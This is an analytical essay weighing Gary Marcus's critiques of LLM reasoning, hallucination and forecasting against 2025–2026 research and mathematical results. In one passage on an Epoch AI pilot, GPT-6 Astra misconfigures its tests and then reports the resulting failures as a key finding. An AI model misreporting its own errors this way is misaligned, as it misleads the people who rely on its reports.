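A sudden collapse doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning or never knew the method. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly but made one mistake in every hundred moves would also collapse at about the same puzzle size.

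A steady error rate can't explain all the results, though. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. In River Crossing, it typically failed by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them in training. If so, Marcus's explanation fits River Crossing better than it fits Tower of Hanoi, the example he chose.

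### The replies and the counter-replies

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Claude Opus wrote most of it.

One of its objections was clearly right. Apple had marked models wrong for not solving River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule, under which a boat that holds three can take at most five pairs across safely. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles, but this barely improved the models' results, since most models had already failed with three pairs.

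Lawsen also attributed the collapse to limits on answer length. At about ten tokens per move, Claude's 64,000-token limit allowed full solutions for up to 12 discs, and an eight-disc solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit, and argued that the models were ending their answers early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain missing moves but not wrong ones, and with eight discs the first wrong move usually came around the 40th or 50th.

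Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disc version of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. The models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared the request to letting a student use software in an integration exam. Their objection is right if the question is what a network can do by itself. For someone who just wants the puzzle solved, it is better to ask for the program, as Marcus would also advise.

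In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus called the replies "weak sauce" and dismissed Lawsen's as an error-ridden joke. But Apple changed its paper because of the River Crossing objection, so at least that part of Lawsen's reply had merit.

Apple's test with the algorithm is also weaker than it looks. A model that already knows the algorithm for Hanoi gains nothing from reading it again. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no improvement. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a search that tries each possible move and backs up if it leads nowhere. A model following it still has to find the solution, so it isn't surprising that the instructions didn't help.

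### Re-tests in 2026

Later experiments confirmed the collapse and made its cause clearer. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Past a certain puzzle size, accuracy often dropped by more than 50%. They expected a model that really reasons to get worse gradually, and took a sharp drop as a sign of pattern matching. But the formula behind the table above, which they also give, predicts a sharp drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

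*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test of whether models can follow a rule. The researchers labelled ten discs in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the model a rule for working out which disc to move at each step. For move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100. The last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disc. Accuracy still collapsed when the researchers asked for many moves.

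In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the right strategy for Hanoi and Checker Jumping but asked for only one move at a time. Ordinary software stored the position and passed it back to the model in a fresh prompt. On Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini got each move wrong at most 8% of the time, even with 12 discs, and a vote among several answers can remove errors that rare. Checker Jumping was harder because the model got a few positions wrong more than half the time, so a vote confirmed the mistake. The researchers then had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed. With this change, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, up from none with single-move prompts alone.

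These results show that the network can apply the rule but loses track of its position in a long computation unless separate software stores that position. A critic can fairly point out that this software does the job of a variable in a program.

Marcus prefers a study from Tufts University by Timothy Duggan and colleagues, who compared robot-control networks with a hybrid system that adds a symbolic planner. On a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best network 34%. With four blocks, which neither had trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the networks never did. The case for built-in structure has mostly lacked direct comparisons like this one. But Marcus notes that the researchers built the hybrid for this purpose, and the networks were robot controllers rather than reasoning models.

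Letting models run code doesn't remove the difficulty with long tasks either. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 46 lengthy computer tasks. The best agent, Grok 4.5, scored at least 95% on only 13. The benchmark appeared in July, so it didn't cover the stronger models released that autumn.

### Reworded sums and renamed blocks

Two older tests show how much reasoning models improved on the LLMs before them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school word problems into templates to vary the names and numbers. In another version, they added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis.

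Kambhampati's group built PlanBench, which includes 600 Blocks World problems. A "mystery" version keeps the same problems but replaces the names of the actions with misleading words, so picking up a block might be called "attack". A conventional planning program solves both versions because it doesn't rely on what the names mean. The table compares o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, with two ordinary LLMs, GPT-4o on the sums and Llama 3.1 405B on the Blocks World problems.

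| Test | Ordinary LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 95% | 95% |
| Same, with names and numbers changed | 95% | 93% |
| Same, with an irrelevant remark | 63% | 77% |
| Blocks World | 63% | 98% |
| Mystery Blocks World | Under 5% | 53% |

Changing the numbers, which gave the Apple study its name, barely affected these large models, although smaller ones lost several points. The irrelevant remark lowered their scores much more, as irrelevant sentences had done to the reading systems of 2017. Reasoning helped most with planning, but o1-preview still solved only 24% of Blocks World problems that needed 20 or more steps, so length was a problem here too.

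These scores are now two years old. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names still lowered the LLMs' scores, but by less than it had for earlier models. A network trained only on planning may also need few examples. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer trained on 30 Blocks World instances solved every test problem of size 39, though one trained on ten solved none.

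### From Olympiad problems to open problems

A mathematical proof is also a long chain of steps in which one error can invalidate the whole proof, so the critics' argument should apply there. Much of the recent work uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Lean is a traditional symbolic system, and its contribution has varied greatly between results.

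In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean, a formal proof system, as part of its search for solutions to that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People translated the problems into Lean, a neural network proposed steps, and Lean rejected any that were invalid. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, some after days of computing, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal standard.

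A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. They read the questions and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, and human mathematicians marked the answers. The models used no proof-checking software, so these results are the clearest evidence that a neural network can carry out long mathematical arguments without it.

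In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus (2026) called this "clearly impressive" and quoted the computer scientist Cal Newport, who said mathematicians had found the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning. Newport thought the most important point was that the model had succeeded by writing out its reasoning, without the elaborate software that other mathematical AI systems needed.

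The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked together to show that it can under a smooth outside force. They had the argument after 88 hours, on 5 September. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it. The agents therefore found the argument before it was formalized, but they may still have used symbolic tools in the search, because they could run code and OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained the model.

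People contributed too. OpenAI's staff assigned versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between them. The general strategy came from mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that blows up, but the force it required wasn't smooth. The AI found a version with a smooth force.

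Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were working on the related Euler equations at the same time and needed Lean more. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent "the most horrendous I have ever read". According to Scientific American, Lean confirmed their proof while its English explanation was still barely readable, and the two then worked through it step by step. In November, according to Terence Tao's blog, they released a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force. That proof also has a version that a computer can check.

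The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, was proved the same month. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) had reported that Claude tried to prove it and failed, but made progress on a related question. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

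*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge released a four-page note and 17.4 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Nobody could read that much code, so confidence in the proof depended on Lean's checker. Lean can't check whether a statement means what mathematicians intend, but experts had already reviewed this one in Mathlib, Lean's public library. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (新智元, 2026) reports that two other tools confirmed that nobody had altered the statement or added an extra assumption. Separately written checkers also checked the whole proof in case Lean itself had a bug, one of them in less than 28 minutes.

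### Marcus on AI mathematics

Marcus has treated these results as impressive but narrow. When OpenAI released a large batch of new mathematics in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had not disclosed its method or failure rate. He thought the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics.

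In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the November proof "truly, genuinely amazing". He argued that Claude could not have done it without Alpöge, and that both had relied on Lean and on Mathlib, whose two million lines took many people years to write. Medicine and business have no equivalent of these tools. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, a feat of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

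The comparison with Deep Blue is poor because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers letters. The point about Lean is partly right. It applies well to AlphaProof and to some extent to the Riemann proof, but not to the 2025 Olympiad answers or to the Navier–Stokes argument, which OpenAI's agents had before anyone formalised it. Lean may still have helped to train these models by showing which of their practice proofs were correct. OpenAI could settle whether it did by publishing its methods, so Marcus's complaint about secrecy is justified.

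His best point is that answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check. Every failed attempt lowered a model's score in Apple's test, but thousands of attempts at a proof can fail, wasting only computing time, as long as one succeeds and somebody can recognise it. OpenAI had its agents try all the open Millennium Prize problems and announced a solution to one. A patient can't use a medical system this way, because neither the patient nor the system may be able to identify the right answer.

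Nobody had written these proofs down before, so they refute the claim that networks can't learn to reason beyond what resembles their training data. They don't refute the charge that networks are unreliable. They are also consistent with the critics' advice to engineers, because in the autumn of 2026 mathematicians accepted millions of lines of AI-written argument only after a symbolic program had checked them.

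## Do hallucinations come from a lack of explicit knowledge?

A lack of explicit knowledge partly explains hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a model that are false or have no support in its sources. Critics blame the way networks store facts, and they are right that an LLM contains nothing like a table with one row per person. But similar networks hallucinate at very different rates depending on how developers train and test them, so storage can't be the whole explanation.

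### Aunt Esther's lottery win

The critics' explanation is based on the requirement that a mind distinguish individuals from kinds. In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus imagined a network learning that his aunt Esther had won the lottery. The kind of network he was criticising has no separate record for Esther and represents her by features she shares with other people.

Suppose a network represents Esther with three units, which stand for "woman", "over 60" and "lives in Massachusetts". Training raises the weight from each unit to "won the lottery" by 0.4, which adds 1.2 to the signal for Esther. A younger woman in Massachusetts shares two of the units, so her signal rises by 0.8, although the network has learned nothing about her. A database would change only Esther's record.

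Marcus thinks LLMs make the same kind of mistake. His *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (May 2025) discusses an AI-written biography of the actor Harry Shearer that called him British, though he was born in Los Angeles, and named his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* as David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. Marcus argues that words for entertainers often appear near the word "British", so a system that predicts words from their neighbours will sometimes attach "British" to an American. He suspects a similar mix-up led an LLM to claim that he owns a pet chicken called Henrietta, since another Gary, Gary Oswalt, illustrated a book with Henrietta in the title.

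These are plausible guesses, but Marcus had no way to look inside the models and check them. The explanation also predicts too many errors. If LLMs always mixed up facts about similar people, they would regularly get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, and they seldom do. A good explanation also has to account for why LLMs match some facts to the right person.

### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, offers an explanation of hallucinations that doesn't mention how a network stores information. It attributes them to two stages of development, starting with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text.

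Their central result links writing to judging. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and use the model as a judge by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Then, approximately:

share of errors when the model writes ≥ 2 × share of mistakes when it judges

A model with no information about somebody's birthday can't judge claims about the date better than a coin toss, so it is wrong half the time. Doubling that rate gives an error rate near 100% when the model has to produce the date. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn well enough to both judge and write correctly.

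The exact version subtracts two corrections. The first is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays. The second measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and pretraining pushes a model towards similar calibration.

Kalai and colleagues estimate the rate of hallucination using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Turing's method then predicts that about 20% of further birthday questions, drawn from the same mix, will concern people who never appeared at all. The training text seldom contains "I don't know" in place of a date, so a model that imitates it will give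 a date for these people too, and will be wrong 364 times out of 365. It should therefore hallucinate on about 20% of the questions. The formal guarantee is slightly weaker. With this much data, a perfectly calibrated model will hallucinate on at least about 18%.

This explains why models reliably get Einstein's birthday right but not an obscure person's. It also contradicts the idea that neural networks are the cause. The proof applies to anything that learns to imitate text in this way, so a symbolic program fitted to the same text would invent birthdays too. Kalai and Vempala had already stressed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the cause has nothing to do with the transformer.

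Yet the same paper gives some support to the case that Marcus and other critics make for explicit records. To show that hallucination isn't inevitable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that consists of a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it can't write a letter or summarise a report.

The paper also allows for errors caused by a poorly suited model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. It received the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one D. This kind of error is closer to what the critics complain about, but writing out more steps fixed it without an added database.

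### Marks for guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop them making things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine this by rewarding guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points for guessing and nothing for admitting doubt. If the test deducted three points for a wrong answer, the expected score for guessing would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model would do better to abstain.

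*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in two OpenAI models' scores on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all the questions and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

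They also tried a simple remedy on four stronger models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The wrong-answer figures below are the paper's accuracy scores minus its penalised scores.

| Model | Right: normal | Right: with check | Wrong: normal | Wrong: with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
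| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, three of the models gave about two-thirds fewer false answers and Claude gave a third fewer, although nobody had given them any new facts. A lack of stored knowledge therefore can't explain the errors that disappeared. But every model also gave fewer right answers, so a company choosing by accuracy alone would reject the check.

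When the researchers stated the marking scheme in each question, models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not nearly enough. With a penalty of three or nine points, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports negative scores for all four models without the check, so they would have done better to answer "I don't know" to everything. This fits Marcus's complaint to Hoffmann that you can't tell an LLM "don't hallucinate" and expect it to comply reliably. The researchers could reply, perhaps rightly, that years of marking for accuracy alone had trained the models to guess, but their experiment can't separate a habit of guessing from an inability to recognise uncertainty.

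### Recognising a name

A model that can't tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones has no basis for abstaining. To find out whether models represent this difference internally, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked small open models from Google and Meta about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features that responded to one group and not the other.

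They found such features, and the same ones worked for all four types of name. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to "Michael Joordan". The Beatles' "Yellow Submarine" counted as known and "Turquoise Submarine" as unknown.

The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues turned up the "unknown" feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B, the model refused almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented details about him when the researchers turned up the "known" feature. The effects were weaker in the larger models they tried.

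The "unknown" feature works at least partly by reducing how much certain attention heads, which normally retrieve facts about a name, attend to that name. The features formed during pretraining, before Google trained the model to refuse, so the later training seems to have used an existing signal.

Anthropic found a similar arrangement in Claude. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default, and "known entity" circuits override the refusal. It declined a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person, until researchers artificially made the name seem familiar. The override can also cause errors without tampering. In the same research, Claude recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he didn't write.

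So these models do hold something like an index of names and a way of fetching facts by name, which is more than critics would expect from overlapping statistics. But a model can recognize a name without having a particular fact about it. If Karpathy's record in a database has no entry under "papers", a search returns an empty field. An LLM has no equivalent of the empty field for each fact, only a general signal of whether the name is familiar. When that signal is wrong, the model produces a likely answer instead. This is the best version of the critics' claim, and it is narrower than Marcus's.

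### Search, retrieval and the figures for 2026

Giving a model records to consult reduces hallucinations but does not eliminate them, which suggests that missing records are not the only cause. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to commercial research tools that look up cases in legal databases. GPT-4 alone hallucinated on 43% of the questions, and the tools on 17% to 33%. Suppliers had advertised some of the tools as free or nearly free of hallucinations.

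That still leaves a lot of error in systems with some of the best legal databases in the world. Marcus cites a 60-question test in which models were given the relevant CNN articles and still hallucinated 15% to 60% of the time. He says the false biography of Shearer came from Google's AI Overviews, which summarises search results, and that Shearer's Wikipedia page would have corrected most of it. *ClashEval* showed that models also sometimes copy errors from a document, such as altered drug doses, when they would have answered correctly without it.

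Marcus takes such cases as proof that LLMs can't check facts. The cases are at least evidence that a store of knowledge isn't enough to prevent hallucinations, because something must also compare each sentence with the store and delete what doesn't match. An LLM can do this some of the time, and ordinary software can do it reliably only for facts in a fixed format.

Training can change how often a model hallucinates, sometimes for the worse, without changing its store of knowledge. In OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3, the model hallucinated on 33% of questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. However, o3 also answered more questions correctly. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall.

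In 2026, models differed widely in how they responded when they didn't have the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by the firm Artificial Analysis, measures a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of those it fails to get right. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right, so it gave wrong answers to about 37 of every 100 questions (86% of the other 43). If it had declined as often as Claude on those 43, it would have given about 15 wrong answers without any extra knowledge.

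Those three models are no longer the newest. Claude Fable 5.2 was released in November, and Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Mollick had used the model a good deal before its release, but this is one experienced user's impression rather than a measured rate.

### The price of explicit knowledge

Cyc is the most determined attempt to give a computer explicit knowledge. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements, such as that people can't be in two places at once. A program draws conclusions from these statements and can show each step. In 1986 Lenat thought the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc had more than 24 million rules and assertions, after well over 1,000 person-years of work, and it was still incomplete.

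When Cyc has no record of a person's birthday, it gives no answer instead of inventing one. It also fails to answer many questions that a child could, because nobody has written down the facts it needs. Its mistakes come from wrong or missing statements, which an engineer can find and fix one at a time. This tradeoff works well for a hospital's list of drug interactions but very badly for open-ended conversation, which LLMs took over within a few years.

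Lenat and Marcus proposed in 2023 that Cyc could check what an LLM writes, while the LLM helped fill Cyc's gaps. The idea is sensible, but the checking would work only where Cyc already had the relevant knowledge, and hand-built collections tend to lack rare facts.

### A tendency that training can reduce

Hallucination is not a necessary defect, because it doesn't survive every change in training. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can always abstain, and the consistency check shows that abstaining removes many errors. But the problem isn't purely a training choice either. Pretraining creates the pressure to guess, and models kept guessing even when told the penalty for errors.

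The evidence best fits the view that hallucination is a tendency. Learning to imitate text leads a model to produce likely statements whether or not it has the facts, and developers can reduce this a lot by rewarding models for expressing doubt and by supplying sources. Marcus was right that a system without separate, checkable records would mix true and false statements, but he was wrong to treat this as unique to neural networks. His account of blended features is also worse at predicting which facts a model will get wrong than a simple count of how often each fact appears in the training text.

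### Mistakes that involve no false fact

Hallucination is only one way that models can be unreliable. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

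In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. All the information it needed was in its own settings, and it hadn't misremembered anything. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style and still produced a graph too crowded to read. Retrieval from a database wouldn't have helped with either task.

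Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Work that falls short can still be useful, but a person has to evaluate it and fix each mistake, as Hong and colleagues had noted in October.

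## How have the critics' dated forecasts and bets turned out?

Most of the critics' dated forecasts came true, but most were easy to get right. Marcus made nearly all of them, usually predicting that known faults would persist or that AGI would not arrive within a year or two. He did worse when he ruled out something specific, most clearly in mathematics. His bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, runs until the end of 2027.

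Marcus's forecasts are a mix of technical ones about what AI will be able to do, commercial ones about prices and profits, and political ones about laws and voters. Only the technical ones test the critique, because a company's profits don't show whether its product is reliable.

### The wall

*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Marcus published in Nautilus in March 2022, made a technical forecast with no deadline. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that language models improved predictably as they grew and trained on more data. Marcus replied that these "scaling laws" were only observations and might not hold forever. He thought the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns", because models larger than GPT-3 had started to falter on measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

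This forecast was wrong about the next model. GPT-4 came out a year later and correctly answered every old prompt in Alexander's essay. Whether the forecast was right about the longer run is still disputed. Marcus considered it confirmed in late 2024, when many people in the industry said that returns from size alone were shrinking. Todd replied in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* that scaling would run out at some point but "clearly hasn't yet". Twenty months later, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, still counted training on more text among four drivers of progress that were working, along with reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model answers, and software that lets a model act as an agent.

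Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. That is easier to defend than the claim that scaling had diminishing returns in 2022, and nobody has refuted it, since developers no longer rely on scale alone.

### GPT-4

On Christmas Day 2022, before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Marcus (2022) made seven technical predictions about the model in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. He also guaranteed, correctly, that "minds will be blown".

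1. GPT-4 would make stupid errors that are hard to foresee. This was right.
2. It would solve many items from old tests but still reason unreliably, particularly in longer and more complex scenarios. This was right too.
3. It would often hallucinate. It did.
4. Developers would not be able to connect its output reliably to other software. This was partly wrong, since OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to a Python interpreter before the end of 2023, though the results were not always dependable.
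5. It would not be AGI. It wasn't.
6. Alignment, which means getting AI to do what people want, would remain unsolved. It did.
7. LLMs would turn out to be only part of AGI, and within a decade the field would shift from pure scaling to combining them with other techniques. The first half is undecided. The second half looks right already, because developers now routinely combine LLMs with code, search and proof checkers.

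The prediction about reasoning is the best of these because it distinguishes what would improve from what wouldn't. It fits GPT-4's performance on multiplication, which collapsed when the numbers grew by one digit. In the others, Marcus mostly predicts that a fault will still exist, without estimating how common it will be. In *What to expect when you're expecting*, he reissued the list for GPT-5 by replacing "GPT-4" and trimming a few lines. Checking both lists would show that the two models had the same kinds of fault, but not how much better one was than the other.

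### The seven for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus tweeted seven short predictions for the year. At year's end he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, graded the same list at Marcus's request. He turned each prediction into its opposite and asked which version described 2024 better. This is a good way to expose vague forecasts, because a forecast that would fit almost any year has no plausible opposite. The opposite of "modest" adoption, for example, is either almost none or some of the fastest in American history, and Habryka thought the second had plainly happened.

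| Prediction for 2024 | Type | Habryka's mark, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at GPT-4's level | Commercial | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Technical | 0 |
| Price wars | Commercial | 1 |
| Little lasting advantage for any company | Commercial | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | Technical | 1 |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | Commercial | 0 |
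| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | Commercial | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of seven, though Habryka said someone could reasonably argue for four. Marcus called the marking uncharitable. He objected that trying a product isn't adopting it, and that he deserved credit for predicting that GPT-5 wouldn't appear when nearly everybody expected it.

Marcus's forecast of no massive advance in 2024 is best judged as right about GPT-5 but wrong about the technology more broadly. GPT-5, his yardstick for such an advance, did not arrive that year, although a prediction market in January had given it a 76% chance. But in September OpenAI previewed o1, which did far better than ordinary LLMs on the disguised Blocks World problems.

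### The lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct but did not say which one was wrong.

Seven of the 17 predictions are technical: AGI would not arrive; no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet; humanoid robots would lack flexibility; generative AI would remain unreliable and still hallucinate and make reasoning errors; and agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. Six are commercial, including that AI companies would make modest profits and that few radiologists would lose their jobs. Three are political or legal, including that there would be little American regulation. The last repeats three predictions that Marcus had made just before OpenAI announced o3.

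Marcus's count of his correct forecasts is believable, given how he worded them. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly exercise by Jessica Taylor, also marks the forecast about the ten tasks as correct, and finds that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. Marcus did worse with a less confident prediction, that 2025 could well be the year AI companies' valuations started to fall. In his next list, he said 2025 would be remembered as the peak of the bubble, but that valuations might rise before they fell.

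For 2026 he offered "six or seven" predictions. One was that this list would be less accurate than the last, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

- Technical: there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and work on neurosymbolic systems and other new approaches would increase. The AGI forecast has held so far by any demanding definition, since in November no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The one about new approaches names no measure, so it is hard to score.
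- Commercial: people would look back on late 2025 as the beginning of the end for the boom. Sales don't show this yet. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, and Xinhua reported in November that the chipmaker Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year. On the other side, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. A bubble can also grow for years before it bursts, and Marcus gave no date for the end.
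- Political: a backlash would grow, AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections, and President Trump might eventually distance himself from it. Trump did say in November that he didn't "mind guardrails", according to Reuters, but Bloomberg reported later that month that he still opposed robust regulation.

In a review of his record, Marcus wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". He had doubted that OpenAI would get another large funding round, but it then raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion. He also admitted that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared.

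### What "no AGI this year" is worth

Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956 and have not yet built AGI. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous compilation, lists people who expected it by now. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that they would match an average person in three to eight years. Both were pioneers of symbolic AI, so people who believe in neural networks aren't the only ones who have made overoptimistic forecasts.

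Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough base rate. If something has not happened for n years in a row, its chance of happening in the next year is 1/(n + 2) under the rule. AGI did not arrive in any of the 69 years from 1956 to 2024, so the rule gives a chance of 1/71, or 1.4%, for 2025. Someone who knew only this history of AI would have predicted "no AGI in 2025" with 98.6% confidence.

The rule doesn't account for how fast AI has been improving, so 1.4% is probably too low for the mid-2020s. But even if the chance was 10%, the forecast that it wouldn't happen was 90% likely to be right. Marcus deserves a little credit for it, mainly because some prominent people were predicting the opposite.

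The same reasoning applies to Marcus's forecasts that hallucinations and reasoning errors would continue. Someone who copied last year's list of faults into this year's forecast would have done as well. To do better than that, Marcus would have to name a test and predict a score.

### 2,218 claims marked by language models

Davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* is the largest attempt to score Marcus, but it has the weakest method. It used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts Marcus had written since May 2022 and to judge them by the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when his claims were specific and technical.

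No person verified the verdicts. In a discussion on frontpage, a news aggregator, Goldblatt said that the main figures came from Claude's judgement, with no published table of evidence for each verdict. ChatGPT's separate check relied on AI companies' documentation. Goldblatt acknowledged that it was circular to have a language model judge claims about language models, and invited readers to check the public data.

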